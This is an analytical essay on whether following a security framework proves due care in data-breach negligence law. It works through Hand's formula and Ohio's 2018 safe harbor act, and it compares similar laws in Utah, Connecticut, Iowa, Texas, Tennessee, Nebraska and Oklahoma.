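# Process compliance as proof of due care: what cybersecurity law shows and what it implies for AI

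## What due care means in law, and what a compliance record can show

In cybersecurity law, process compliance means following a published standard for managing security risk. A company sued after hackers steal its customers' data can argue that, by following such a standard, it did what a prudent company would have done. American courts have usually treated compliance as one piece of evidence among others. Ohio's 2018 safe harbor law and the state laws that followed go further and let some organizations use compliance to defeat certain claims. Legislators have since written similar defenses into statutes on artificial intelligence, where the standard is a framework for managing the risks of an AI system.

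Whether an organization acted carefully is a separate question from whether its system was secure, meaning hard to break into in fact. An organization can take care and still be breached, or be careless for years without trouble. A negligence suit concerns the organization's conduct, while the people whose data it holds mostly want to know whether the system is secure.

### Negligence and the cost of precautions

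Negligence is part of tort law, which lets injured people recover money from whoever wrongfully injured them. A claimant has to prove that the defendant owed a duty to take care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of injury that courts compensate. Breach of duty means falling short of due care (also called reasonable care), the conduct courts expect of a prudent person or firm in the circumstances.

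Victims of data breaches can struggle to establish any of these elements. On duty, *Defining "Reasonable" Cybersecurity* (Shackelford, Boustead and Makridis, 2023) cites a 2018 ruling in which Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that an employer who requires personal information from its staff must safeguard it. On harm, it cites a 2020 decision in which a federal court in Maryland let Marriott customers proceed based on identity theft and the money they had spent limiting the damage. A compliance record matters mainly to another element, breach of duty.

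The best-known formula for breach of duty comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a case in the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. In January 1944, a tug's deckhand and a harbormaster adjusted the lines holding a row of barges to a Manhattan pier, but the row broke loose. One barge, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in her, and she sank with her cargo of flour. Nearby tugs with pumps could have kept her afloat, but her attendant had gone ashore the evening before and nobody was on board to notice the leak. Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner should bear part of the loss.

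He reasoned that the owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who leaves out a precaution is liable when

B < P × L

Hand put no figures into the formula. He held only that in a crowded wartime harbor, during daylight working hours, the owner should have had someone aboard. The owner's share of the losses depended on causation. The attendant's absence did not cause the barges to break loose, since the two men adjusting the lines would have ignored any protest from him, so the owner recovered in full for the collision. The owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking, which an attendant could have prevented.

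Suppose a retailer lets its staff log in from home with only a password. Each year there is a 3% chance that an intruder gets in with a stolen password, and the breach would do $4 million of damage, most of it to customers. The expected loss is 0.03 × $4 million, or $120,000 a year. A second login factor, such as a code from a phone, would cost $60,000 a year and cut the chance to 0.5%, reducing the expected loss to $20,000. Due care requires the second factor because it avoids $100,000 of expected harm for $60,000. A monitoring service that removed the remaining risk would cost $250,000 a year and save only $20,000, so the retailer may decline it. Each year, one in 200 retailers that take due care in this situation will still suffer this kind of breach.

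Comparing the position before and after a precaution is how the Sedona Conference, a legal research group, adapted Hand's formula to data security. Security is unreasonable on its test if

B₂ − B₁ < (P × H)₁ − (P × H)₂

where H is the harm, 1 marks the safeguards the organization had and 2 marks the alternative. Shackelford and colleagues admire the test but doubt that many people can use it. The numbers are often unavailable, and they suspect that a small business owner would find the formula more confusing than a list of twenty controls (a control is a specific safeguard, such as patching software). A further difficulty is that L includes harm to other people. If our retailer would bear only $500,000 of the $4 million itself, the second factor saves it $12,500 a year on its own books, and a manager who looks no further will not buy it.

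### Custom, statutes and compliance

Because judges seldom have the figures, the parties argue from what other people do and from what the rules require. Hand had dealt with custom fifteen years earlier, in the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia to New York passed a safe anchorage in fair weather, met a gale off New Jersey and lost two barges. Other tows had heard the forecast by radio and taken shelter. The two tugs had only their masters' private radio sets, and neither set worked. Hand rejected the argument that the towing business had not generally adopted radios. He wrote that usual practice is normally prudent practice, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up new devices, and that courts ultimately decide what is required.

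About 250 later opinions cite the case. In 2013 the Seventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, repeated that even formal industry standards do not settle whether a defendant was negligent. Hand said more than he needed to, though. He found that no custom existed, because one towing company supplied radios and the others left the matter to their crews, so he only had to side with the more careful company.

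A less famous part of the opinion is more relevant to compliance records. The barges leaked, and their pumps failed. Under the shipping contracts, the barge owner could escape liability for the cargo by showing that it had taken "reasonable means" to make the barges seaworthy, which amounts to a due care defense by agreement. Hand considered the condition of the barges separately from the owner's diligence, and the owner lost on both. The barges could not withstand an ordinary March gale. Somebody had inspected the pumps, but Hand called the inspections perfunctory and held that sufficient ones would have prevented the loss. An inspection record alone would have looked much the same whether the inspections were perfunctory or sufficient.

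Courts treat compliance with a statute similarly. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practicing lawyers, publishes the Restatements of Torts, summaries of the common law that courts often follow. It has long held that compliance with a safety statute is evidence of due care, but that a jury may still find the defendant negligent. Legislators usually set a minimum, and circumstances may call for more.

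Breaking a statute has a much stronger effect. Under the *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), a person who violates a statute without excuse is negligent, with no further inquiry into prudence, if lawmakers designed the statute to prevent that type of accident and to protect a group that includes the victim. Lawyers call this negligence per se. CALI's *Negligence Per Se and Res Ipsa Loquitur*, a chapter of an open torts textbook, describes courts as borrowing the legislature's standard of care. One accepted excuse is that the defendant took reasonable care in trying to comply.

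A court can borrow a standard of care from a statute only if the statute sets a specific one. Bexis, a blogger on the defense side of drug and device litigation, lists vagueness among the grounds for refusing negligence per se. A statute that requires "reasonable security" has this problem, because the court must decide whether a firm's security was reasonable before it can decide whether the firm violated the statute. Voluntary frameworks have even less authority, because courts generally treat private standards and agency recommendations as custom.

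The pattern has exceptions in both directions. Primerus, a network of law firms, cites a 2015 case in which a federal court in Virginia gave a defendant judgment without a trial because it had complied with an industry standard. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court ruled in late 2023 that juries in product liability cases should not hear about compliance. In *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes*, Geistfeld (2014) thinks courts should apply a single principle to both negligence per se and the compliance defense, by asking whether the policy decision in the statute is relevant to the tort claim before them. *The T.J. Hooper* illustrates this, because the federal statute on ships' radios covered transmitters for calling for help and so gave Hand no guidance on receivers for hearing forecasts.

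In *Evidence of Compliance*, Wittlin (2024) distinguishes the ways a jury might use such evidence in a product case. Compliance may bear on whether the defendant behaved reasonably. It may instead serve as something like the regulator's expert opinion that the product is not unreasonably dangerous, or as indirect proof of a specific fact behind the regulator's decision. Wittlin thinks the expert-opinion use best explains why most courts admit the evidence, but she also finds it troublesome. She would admit the evidence only if the party offering it gives the jury enough information to judge how much it proves. The same condition suits security standards, because a defendant can easily move from claiming that it followed the framework to claiming that the system was safe.

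### "Reasonable security" across the states

How much a security standard proves about due care depends partly on what a state means by reasonable security, and states differ on this. Shackelford and colleagues surveyed state law as it stood around 2021 and found that many statutes require firms to have "reasonable" security but few define it. Florida, Texas and California were among the states that left it undefined.

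Legislatures and officials that did add content added different things. California's attorney general advised in 2016 that firms should, at a minimum, adopt every applicable safeguard on a list from the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit. A later California law on internet-connected devices accepts either a unique preset password or a forced change of login details before first use. Massachusetts requires firms to have a written program, a person in charge of it and penalties for staff who break its rules. Oregon accepts compliance with federal financial or health privacy law. Nevada requires firms to encrypt personal data before sending it. A firm with customers in all of these states would have to satisfy a list, a management program and a technical rule, and it could meet any one of them while failing another.

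Federal law was no clearer. The Federal Trade Commission, the main federal enforcer in this area, had never explicitly defined reasonable security, although its orders implied that a firm's security program should suit its size and the sensitivity of its data. In 2018 a federal appeals court told the Commission to be more specific. Shackelford and colleagues doubt that anyone can state a universal baseline. They favor a sliding scale that accounts for costs and the sensitivity of the data, with minimum precautions for everyone.

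Because these definitions are so loose, a published framework appeals to firms that want evidence of due care. In the same study's survey of Indiana organizations, about 30% of respondents said their organization used an outside framework for security decisions, and another 34% did not know. Of those with a framework, 59% used the NIST Cybersecurity Framework. Only 197 organizations, roughly 6% of those contacted, gave complete answers, and those that replied were probably more interested in security than most.

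### What a process standard contains

A process standard is a published set of steps for managing risk. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, publishes the Cybersecurity Framework, and in version 2.0 NIST (2024) divides security work into six functions:

- **Govern:** set strategy, policy and responsibilities.
- **Identify:** find out what equipment, data and suppliers the organization has and what threatens them.
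- **Protect:** put safeguards in place.
- **Detect:** watch for attacks.
- **Respond:** contain an incident and report it.
- **Recover:** restore what the incident damaged.

These break down into 22 categories and 106 subcategories. Typical entries include keeping a hardware inventory, authenticating users, and testing backups. NIST calls the entries "outcomes," which can mislead, because they describe the organization's own practices and none measures how often attackers succeed.

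To use the framework, an organization describes its current practices in one profile and the practices it wants in another, then plans how to close the gaps. It chooses the target itself and, under one subcategory, records its own appetite for risk. Two firms holding the same kind of data can therefore both follow the framework faithfully and aim at different levels of protection. NIST also describes four tiers, from "Partial" to "Adaptive," which rate how rigorously an organization manages risk. NIST states that the framework is "not a checklist of actions to perform" and that it prescribes neither results nor the means of reaching them.

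The retailer's login problem shows how the framework differs from other kinds of standard. The framework's entry is that the organization authenticates its users, and a password alone might satisfy it if the retailer's risk assessment supported that choice. A list of required controls would contain a line such as "a second factor for every remote login," which an assessor could check in an afternoon. To test results, the retailer would hire someone to try logging in with stolen passwords and count the successes. These standards assess different things, so a firm can do well on one and badly on another.

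The framework fits Hand's formula rather well. Its subcategories include recording the likelihood and impact of threats, and choosing and tracking a response to each. The resulting records contain the firm's estimates of P and L and its decision about B, and, if dated honestly, they come from before the breach. A court can use them to judge whether the decision was sensible. But it cannot take the firm's appetite for risk as the measure of due care, since much of the loss falls on people who had no say in setting it.

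### How much a certificate proves

A certificate is an assessor's finding that an organization met a standard at a given time. Its strength as evidence of security depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the share of secure firms that hold a certificate divided by the share of insecure firms that do. Defendants rarely supply this comparison.

Suppose that half of 1,000 firms are secure, and that 90% of the secure firms and 80% of the insecure ones hold a certificate. Then 450 secure firms and 400 insecure firms have one. A certified firm picked at random has a 52.9% chance (450 in 850) of being secure, compared with 50% for a firm picked from all 1,000. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125, and a ratio of 1 would mean that the certificate carried no information about whether a firm is secure.

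The certificate's value as evidence depends mainly on how many insecure firms can obtain it, and the high pass rate among secure firms adds little. If only 20% of insecure firms could obtain it, the ratio would be 4.5, and a certificate would raise the probability that a firm is secure from 50% to about 82%. In the original example, 50 secure firms and 100 insecure ones lack the certificate, so a firm without one has a 33% chance of being secure. Failing an easy standard is more informative than passing it, which gives some support to the courts' practice of treating a violation as decisive and compliance as merely relevant.

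All of this concerns whether the system is secure. The same certificate has a separate likelihood ratio for whether the firm was careful. That ratio may well be higher, because a firm that never thinks about security is unlikely to go through an assessment. A number estimated for one question therefore shouldn't be used for the other.

### The case for process evidence

A record of process is still useful in a negligence case. Courts judge a defendant on what it knew and could have done before the event, and a record from that time is direct evidence of both. The breach itself is a much cruder guide to whether the defendant took due care. Hand wrote in *The T.J. Hooper* that a barge that leaks in a gale is not necessarily unseaworthy, since heavy seas will expose weak spots "which no diligence can discover." Shackelford and colleagues similarly conclude that any organization can suffer a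 breach, whatever it spends. Their example is FireEye, a leading security company whose breach became public in December 2020 after attackers came in through a supplier.

At the retailer's breach rates, about 5 of every 1,000 retailers with the second login factor would suffer a breach in a year, compared with about 30 of every 1,000 with passwords alone. If the two groups were the same size, one in seven of the breached retailers would have taken due care, and a court that inferred carelessness from the breach would wrong all of them.

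A record without breaches is also weak evidence of care. After one year without a breach, the chance that a given retailer belongs to the careful thousand rises from 50% to 50.6%, a smaller increase than the near-worthless certificate produced. After ten such years, it is about 56%. Serious breaches are too rare at any one firm for its own history to reveal much, so outcome evidence (data on what happened, or on how a system performed under test) is useful mainly when someone pools data from many firms or tests the system directly.

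Pooling organizations of different sizes can also mislead, by making precautions appear to cause breaches. In the Indiana survey, 94% of organizations with more than 50 employees had taken steps to prevent attacks, compared with 74% of smaller ones. Among those that answered the question, 41% of the larger organizations reported a successful attack in the previous three years, compared with 9% of the smaller ones. Larger organizations are more tempting targets and probably have more people watching for intrusions, so they suffer more intrusions and notice a larger share of them.

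## Ohio's 2018 safe harbor law and the state laws that followed

In 2018 Ohio gave companies a way to defeat a tort claim over a data breach by proving that they had followed a recognized security framework. The defense succeeds if the company meets the act's conditions, whereas elsewhere compliance is usually only evidence of due care. Since 2010 Nevada had limited damages for businesses that met the payment card industry's standard, but Ohio was the first state to offer a choice of general frameworks, and several later laws copy its wording.

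### The Nationwide breach

The act grew out of a 2012 breach at Nationwide, an Ohio insurer. According to Curtiss (2026) in *Carrot Beats Stick*, regulators and state attorneys general, including Ohio's Mike DeWine, investigated for five years. During settlement talks, the parties kept asking what counted as reasonable security, but nobody answered the question.

In an interview at a 2015 security conference, Kirk Herath, then Nationwide's chief privacy officer, roughly defined reasonableness as what most people are doing, or best practice for an industry. The interview appears in Tenable's *Save Yourself Money by Getting Ahead of Legal Requirements for Data Security*. That standard rests on custom, which does not bind courts, so a company that matched its peers still could not know whether it would win a lawsuit.

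DeWine asked a group of private-sector experts which practices businesses should follow and how the state could get them to do so. The group thought that trying to scare businesses had failed, and it proposed an economic reward instead. Herath, a lawyer for the breached company, played a large part in creating the act and helped design the defense. The group did not manage to include protection from the attorney general's enforcement actions.

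Curtiss gives some of the credit to Kamala Harris, who as California's attorney general issued the 2016 advice on the Center for Internet Security's list of safeguards. But Harris treated the list as a minimum, so a company that ignored it lacked reasonable security. Ohio's legislators inferred the converse, that a company that follows a framework has done enough. This inference is often weaker, as in the earlier example of 1,000 firms, where holding a certificate was less informative than lacking one.

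### What the act requires

The act took effect on November 2, 2018, and is now a chapter of the Ohio Revised Code, *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*. Under section 1354.01, businesses of any size can use the defense, as can nonprofits, banks and universities. The defense applies to data breaches, which the section defines as incidents in which someone without authorization both gains access to computerized data and acquires it, creating a material risk of identity theft or other fraud. The act therefore seems not to cover an attack that locks a hospital's files without copying them, or a patient's claim over delayed treatment.

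The main conditions for the defense are in Section 1354.02. A company must "create, maintain, and comply with" a written cybersecurity program with administrative, technical and physical safeguards. The program can cover personal information alone or restricted information as well. Personal information is roughly a name combined with an identifier such as a Social Security or bank account number. Restricted information is other unencrypted data that could identify people and expose them to fraud. A company whose program covers only personal information cannot use this defense when thieves take restricted information.

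The program must have three aims:

- to protect the security and confidentiality of the information;
- to protect against any anticipated threats or hazards to it;
- to protect against unauthorized access and acquisition that would probably create a material risk of identity theft or other fraud.

The act requires only that the company design the program for these purposes. A breach does not show that the company failed to do so, and the defense would be useless if any breach defeated it.

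The scale of the program is appropriate if the company bases it on five factors: its size and complexity, the nature of its activities, the sensitivity of the information, the cost and availability of security tools, and its own resources. Several of these would also go into a Hand calculation, although the act gives no rule for weighing them. The last factor favors poor companies, so a small clinic may qualify with weaker protection than a large hospital would need for equally sensitive records, leaving the clinic's patients at greater risk.

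Section 1354.03 lists the frameworks. A company can choose, or combine, any of these:

- the NIST Cybersecurity Framework;
- NIST Special Publication 800-171, a set of security requirements;
- NIST Special Publications 800-53 and 800-53A, a catalog of controls with methods for assessing them;
- the assessment framework of FedRAMP, the federal program for cloud services;
- the Center for Internet Security's controls;
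- the ISO/IEC 27000 family of international standards.

A regulated company can instead rely on the security rules in federal health, financial or government-information law, but its program must reasonably conform to all the relevant rules. Companies that use the payment card industry's standard must combine it with a framework from the main list.

When the publisher of a listed framework revises it, companies have one year from the publication date to conform to the new version. NIST published version 2.0 of its framework in 2024, so a program that conformed to the previous version stopped qualifying on that basis in 2025 unless the company had updated it. Section 1354.04 does not create a right to sue over a failure to meet the act's conditions, and section 1354.05 preserves the rest of the act if a court strikes down part of it.

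The defense applies only to tort claims alleging that a lack of reasonable security controls led to the breach. The claim can be brought under Ohio law or in an Ohio court. A customer can still sue for breach of contract, and the attorney general can still enforce other statutes. Curtiss overstates the act's protection by describing it as effective immunity from civil lawsuits.

### Who must prove what

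Because the act creates an affirmative defense, the company has to raise and prove it. The claimant first has to prove the usual elements of negligence. The company then has to show that it had and followed a written program that met the conditions on aims, scale and frameworks. It does not have to show that its safeguards worked, or that no cheap precaution would have stopped the attack. If the company fails to prove the defense, the claimant still has to prove negligence, and the company can still offer its records as ordinary evidence of care.

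Proving conformity may be expensive. *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation*, a law firm's note to clients, pointed out that many of the listed frameworks, including NIST's, have no standard certification process, so a company that follows one of them cannot prove conformity by giving the court a certificate. Its expert will argue that the program "reasonably conforms" to a document that prescribes no results, and the claimant's expert will disagree. The legislature's analysts expected fewer lawsuits and quicker dismissals, according to Quinn Emanuel's *New State-Level Safe Harbor Statutes Attempt to Curb Data Breach Litigation Risks* (2025). But quick dismissals seem unlikely while the defense depends on disputed facts about what a security team did over several years.

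The duty to comply with one's own program also gives companies a reason to set looser requirements for themselves. Suppose one company's program requires staff to patch critical flaws within 14 days, and they take 20. Another company allows 60 days, and its staff take 50. On a strict reading, the first company loses the defense and the second keeps it, although the first patches much faster. The requirements on a program's aims and scale should stop companies from writing very lax programs, but a cautious lawyer will still recommend the longer of two acceptable deadlines.

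### Ray's reading of the act

In *Ohio's Data Protection Act and/as a Process-Based Approach to "Reasonable" Security*, Ray (2022) argues that the act in effect defines reasonable security as a process. To qualify for the act's defense, an organization must conform to a listed framework, which involves assessing its own risks and selecting safeguards to match. Ray thinks this definition could give organizations more specific guidance than the word "reasonable" alone while leaving them some flexibility. He is close to the approach himself, since his law school, CSU Cleveland-Marshall, credited his work in connection with a later Ohio privacy bill that used a NIST framework as a safe harbor.

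The retailer from the Hand example is negligent under Hand's formula because it has not bought the second login factor. Suppose it follows the NIST framework. It has assessed the risk of stolen passwords, recorded a decision to accept that risk, and done everything else in its written program. It then has a respectable argument that it qualifies for the defense, because the framework's entry on authentication does not specify a second factor.

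The claimant's best reply is that the program was too small, because two-factor authentication was cheap and widely available. But under the act, the scale is appropriate if the company "based" it on the five statutory factors. A memo showing that managers considered the cost of two-factor authentication and decided against it may satisfy that condition, even if they decided badly. A court could interpret the act to require a sensible decision, but that would bring back much of the uncertainty that the drafters wanted to remove.

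Ray's description fits some of the listed standards less well. A retailer that didn't require a second factor for remote logins would fail the same test if it chose a standard that listed that control. But the company chooses the standard, and its lawyer would point it toward one it already satisfies. So Ray still seems to be right about what the act allows. A company can therefore have a complete defense to negligence while falling short of due care as Hand defined it.

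The defense may still benefit customers overall if it persuades companies with no security program to start one, since customers could gain more from those programs than they lose when a careless company escapes a claim. Whether companies have responded this way is an empirical question that Ray's argument about the meaning of the act does not help answer.

### How other states changed the terms

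Other states have varied what a company must do and what it receives in return. Crowell & Moring's *Reducing Your Exposure* (2026) lists the laws in force in April 2026 and names Oklahoma's as the most recent.

| State and start date | What the company must show | What it gets | Exceptions for bad conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2018 | A written program that reasonably conforms to a listed framework, and compliance with it | A defense to tort claims | None stated |
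| Utah, 2021 | A similar program, in place at the time of the breach, and reasonable compliance with it | A defense to claims of poor security, response or notification | Failure to act on actual notice of the threat |
| Connecticut, 2021 | A program that conforms to a listed framework, and compliance with it | No punitive damages in tort | Gross negligence, or willful or wanton conduct |
| Iowa, 2023 | A program like Ohio's, possibly with minimum spending | A defense to tort claims | None stated |
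| Tennessee, 2024 | No program | No liability in class actions | Gross negligence, or willful and wanton misconduct |
| Texas, September 2025 | Fewer than 250 employees and a program suited to the company's size | No exemplary damages | None stated |
| Nebraska, September 2025 | No program | No liability in class actions | Willful, wanton or gross negligence |
| Oklahoma, January 2026 | Reasonable safeguards and notice of the breach | No civil penalties, and a defense to civil actions under the notification act | None stated |

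Utah's *Cybersecurity Affirmative Defense Act* (2021) gives companies a broader defense than Ohio's law and in some ways demands less of them. Unlike Ohio's, the defense is not limited to tort claims. Companies that follow their own response and notification protocols also get a defense to claims that they handled a breach badly or failed to tell the people affected. They need only "reasonably" comply with their programs, so a company that took 20 days to install a patch its program required within 14 would have a good chance of keeping the defense.

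Curtiss objects that a written program is useless if the company does not follow it. That seems too strict, since requiring perfect compliance punishes companies for setting themselves demanding targets. Her objection that Utah's act leaves out restricted information is more persuasive, because a hospital could spend its security budget on protecting personal information and neglect other data that would identify its patients.

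Oddly, Utah's list of frameworks omits the NIST Cybersecurity Framework. But a company can qualify without any outside framework if it runs its own "reasonable security program". The program needs a coordinator, procedures for detecting, preventing and responding to breaches, trained staff, regular risk assessments, and adjustments when circumstances change. A company that follows the NIST framework carefully would probably have all of these.

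Utah is the only one of these states to withdraw the defense from a company that knew about a threat and ignored it. The exception applies if the company had actual notice of the threat, did not take known remedial steps within a reasonable time, and suffered the breach because of that threat. As Curtiss notes, the statute does not specify which side must prove these conditions.

A further clause greatly narrows the exception by providing that a risk assessment does not count as actual notice. The retailer would therefore keep the defense despite its own report on stolen passwords, but would probably lose it if a supplier had warned that criminals were selling its staff's passwords. The clause has a sensible purpose, since companies might stop looking for weaknesses if any finding could make them lose a lawsuit. But it also excludes what is often the best evidence of what managers knew. At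 common law, the retailer's report would be among the claimant's strongest exhibits.

Utah's legislators also tried to extend the act beyond the state. If a contract has a clause selecting Utah law, the act applies "to the fullest extent possible" even when the customer sues elsewhere. A company with customers across the country could put such a clause in its terms of service, although courts in other states may not always honor it.

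The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Incentivizing the Adoption of Cybersecurity Standards for Businesses* (2021) sets stricter conditions than Ohio's law and gives companies far less protection. A company's cybersecurity program must conform to a framework, whereas Ohio requires only that it "reasonably" conform, and companies have six months to adopt a revision to the framework. The legislature left the company's resources out of the factors that determine how extensive the program must be. A company that meets these conditions avoids only punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant on top of compensating the victim. Hinshaw & Culbertson's *Connecticut Cybersecurity Bill Prohibiting Punitive Damages for Businesses Advances in State Legislature* reported that an earlier version of the bill contained a full affirmative defense.

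Even that protection may do little. Courts generally reserve punitive damages for conduct much worse than ordinary carelessness, and the Connecticut rule does not apply if the poor security resulted from gross negligence or from willful or wanton conduct. A company whose conduct falls outside that exception already faced little risk of punitive damages. Curtiss also doubts that the law gives companies much incentive, mainly because they receive so little for meeting strict conditions.

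Governor Greg Abbott signed Texas's law in June 2025 (Workplace Privacy Report, *Texas Enacts Liability Shield from Punitive Damages for Certain Small Businesses*, 2025). The bill as introduced had no limit on company size (Texas Legislature, *S.B. No. 2610*), but the final version covers only companies with fewer than 250 employees. It protects them from exemplary (punitive) damages if they demonstrate that they had a qualifying cybersecurity program at the time of the breach (Texas Business and Commerce Code, *Cybersecurity Program*, 2025).

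The requirements depend on the number of employees:

- Companies with fewer than 20 have "simplified requirements," including password policies and suitable staff training.
- Those with 20 to 99 have "moderate requirements," including the first group of the Center for Internet Security's controls.
- Those with 100 to 249 must comply with a recognized framework.

The Texas law is poorly drafted. A separate paragraph requires every program to conform to a recognized framework. Read literally, this means a shop with ten employees has to do everything the largest companies do, so the law's size tiers have no effect. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Provides Small Businesses with Limited Immunity for Some Data Breaches* also criticizes the law for leaving "simplified" and "moderate" unclear.

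Connecticut's law looks weaker than Texas's for any company small enough to use both, although the same article calls the Texas version the weakest of the state laws. Unlike Connecticut's, the Texas rule has no exception for gross negligence, so a small company with a qualifying program can avoid exemplary damages in the cases where a court might otherwise award them.

### Iowa's spending rule

Iowa began with Ohio's text but replaced the factors for judging the scale of a program with a formula. Under Iowa Code's *Tort Liability — Cybersecurity Programs*, the scale is appropriate if the program costs at least as much to operate as the company's "maximum probable loss." This means the greatest "damage expectation" that could reasonably result from a breach, and the damage expectation is the total possible damage multiplied by its probability:

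program cost ≥ P × L

The company has to recalculate the loss at least once a year. The definition doesn't set a period for either figure, but annual amounts are the natural choice.

The right-hand side is the expected loss from Hand's formula. The left-hand side is the cost of the whole program, whereas Hand used the cost of one omitted precaution. Suppose the retailer's program currently costs $70,000 a year, with a 3% chance of a $4 million breach.

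| What the retailer does | Program cost | Maximum probable loss | Meets Iowa's rule? | Due care under Hand's test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | $70,000 | $120,000 | No | No |
| Buys the second login factor | $130,000 | $20,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Spends $50,000 on tools that stop no attacks | $120,000 | $120,000 | Yes | No |

The retailer that wastes $50,000 meets the spending rule, even though it has left out a precaution that would save more than it costs.

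A careful company can also fall short of Iowa's formula. For example, a hospital might spend $600,000 a year on every worthwhile precaution and still face a 1% chance of a breach that would cause $100 million in damage. The best remaining precaution costs $150,000 and would reduce the expected loss by only $50,000, so the hospital may decline it under Hand's test. Iowa's formula, however, requires the hospital's program to cost $1 million, the remaining expected loss. Even with the extra precaution, the hospital would be spending $750,000 against a required $950,000. Total spending need not equal the remaining expected loss at the point where further precautions stop being worthwhile.

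The definition of the loss is also open to dispute. The retailer might also face a 0.2% chance that someone steals its whole customer database and does $30 million of damage. That adds $60,000 of expected loss, for a total of $180,000, but the "greatest" single expected loss is still $120,000. The statute also does not specify whose damage counts. If the retailer counts only the $500,000 it would bear itself, its maximum probable loss is $15,000 and its present program passes easily.

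Curtiss worries that a crafty company could exploit the shortage of reliable data to spend less, since the company does the calculation itself. She also finds the formula circular, because better security lowers the loss that determines how much a company must spend. In the retailer's case, buying the second factor cuts the threshold from $120,000 to $20,000, which is harmless because it rewards effective spending. The bigger problem is that ineffective spending counts just as much toward the threshold.

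Companies may be able to ignore the formula altogether, because a later paragraph in the same section provides that a company "satisfies all requirements of this section" if its program reasonably conforms to a recognized framework. On the plain wording, conformity is enough, and the formula is at most an alternative way to show that a program is large enough. Quinn Emanuel instead read the formula as a requirement and concluded that a company expecting $5 million in probable losses, such as one with $100 million at stake and a 5% chance of a breach, would have to spend at least $5 million. The first reading makes Iowa's law much more useful to companies, but it gives the formula almost no effect, and courts dislike interpretations that make a legislature's words pointless.

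### Oklahoma, Tennessee and Nebraska

Oklahoma's new law, an amendment to the state's breach notification act, took effect on January 1, 2026. Companies that use "reasonable safeguards" and give the required notice of a breach avoid civil penalties and can use their compliance as a defense in a civil action under the act. According to a post on LexBlog (2025), the penalties can reach $150,000 per breach. A company that gives notice but lacks reasonable safeguards faces a penalty of up to $75,000 plus actual damages. An earlier Oklahoma law, from 2023, gives hospitals a separate defense.

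Companies that comply with the federal health or financial privacy laws, or with the hospital law, automatically satisfy the new rules. For everyone else, the test is again reasonableness, which nobody could define in the Nationwide talks. Because the defense covers actions under the notification act, it should not affect an ordinary negligence suit.

Tennessee and Nebraska protect companies without requiring a security program. Under Tennessee's May 2024 law, a company is not liable in a class action over a cybersecurity event unless its gross negligence or willful and wanton misconduct caused the event. The Nebraska Legislature's *LB241* (2025) uses nearly the same words. Governor Jim Pillen signed it in March 2025, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Nebraska Enacts Law Protecting Companies from Class Action Liability for Cyber Events* (2025).

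Customers can still sue individually for ordinary negligence, but few will. If a breach costs each of 100,000 customers $40, the total harm is $4 million, but no lawyer will take a $40 case. Combining the claims in a class action makes them worth bringing. Quinn Emanuel thought Tennessee's law was probably the most protective in the country, and that looks right for large companies.

These two laws give a company the same protection whether or not it has a certified security program, so they do not treat compliance as proof of due care. A company loses the protection if it is grossly negligent, and a security program would still help to show that it was not. Troutman Pepper's *Cybersecurity Safe Harbors* (2024) notes that it is unclear what Tennessee courts will count as gross negligence in cybersecurity, and advises companies to document their practices. But a company that is merely careless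 does not need such records to escape a class action. Tennessee's general privacy law, which took effect in July 2025, separately provides a defense closer to Ohio's for companies whose written privacy policies reasonably conform to NIST's Privacy Framework.

### The 2024 vetoes

Two governors rejected safe harbor bills in 2024. Florida's bill would have protected local governments and businesses from tort claims if they substantially complied with certain standards. Governor Ron DeSantis vetoed it on June 26. Troutman Pepper quotes his warning that the bill "could result in Floridians' data being less secure," because it protected organizations "for only substantially complying with standards." He also thought it could leave consumers without adequate recourse after a breach.

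His point about recourse applies to any safe harbor that works, since it must defeat some claims that would otherwise succeed. His claim about security is a prediction, and supporters of these laws predict the opposite. Ohio's "reasonably conforms" standard allows about as much leeway as Florida's "substantially," so Ohio's experience would be the obvious place to check which prediction is right.

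West Virginia's bill combined features of the Ohio and Iowa laws, including a periodic calculation of maximum probable loss. Troutman Pepper understood the bill to let companies meet its requirements by reasonably conforming to a listed framework, which resembles the more generous reading of Iowa's law. Governor Jim Justice vetoed the bill in a letter that Quinn Emanuel dates to March 27, 2024. He cited unintended consequences and did not want to give immunity to international companies such as TikTok. No state law discussed here excludes companies for being foreign, although Texas's size limit excludes large ones.

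Florida's veto did not change the state's common law. Troutman Pepper suggested that the veto might embolden claimants to argue that even full compliance with a framework falls short of due care, but they could already make that argument before the veto.

### Use in court and effect on security

More than seven years after Ohio's act took effect, Curtiss reported that these laws had not been tested in court and that their impact was "yet to be seen." Nobody therefore knows how strictly a judge would read "comply" or "reasonably conforms," or whether Iowa's spending rule binds anyone.

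Bob Hackett, a state senator who co-sponsored the Ohio act, knew of no court test either. In comments that Curtiss quotes, he said the law was probably discouraging some people from suing and giving businesses a greater sense of protection. He may be right, but the lack of court tests could have other causes. Claimants may plead contract instead of tort, or sue in another state. Companies may settle before any judge rules on the defense, or may not trust their records enough to raise it. The lack of rulings therefore doesn't show how strong the defense is.

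In a 2019 paper that Curtiss cites, Ray and two co-authors warned that both sides might shop for a favorable court and that litigation over which state's law applies could increase. A breach at a national company affects customers in every state, and a company with a strong defense in Ohio may have none against customers who sue in their home states under those states' laws.

Curtiss would solve this with a federal safe harbor for health care. She would require actual compliance and continual monitoring, let companies use the defense against contract as well as tort claims, and deny it to those that ignored a known threat. The proposal chooses sensibly among the states' terms, but it would extend nationwide a policy whose effect on breaches nobody has yet shown. *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, criticizes a U.S. Senate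 proposal that would restrict lawsuits and state enforcement against major technology firms.

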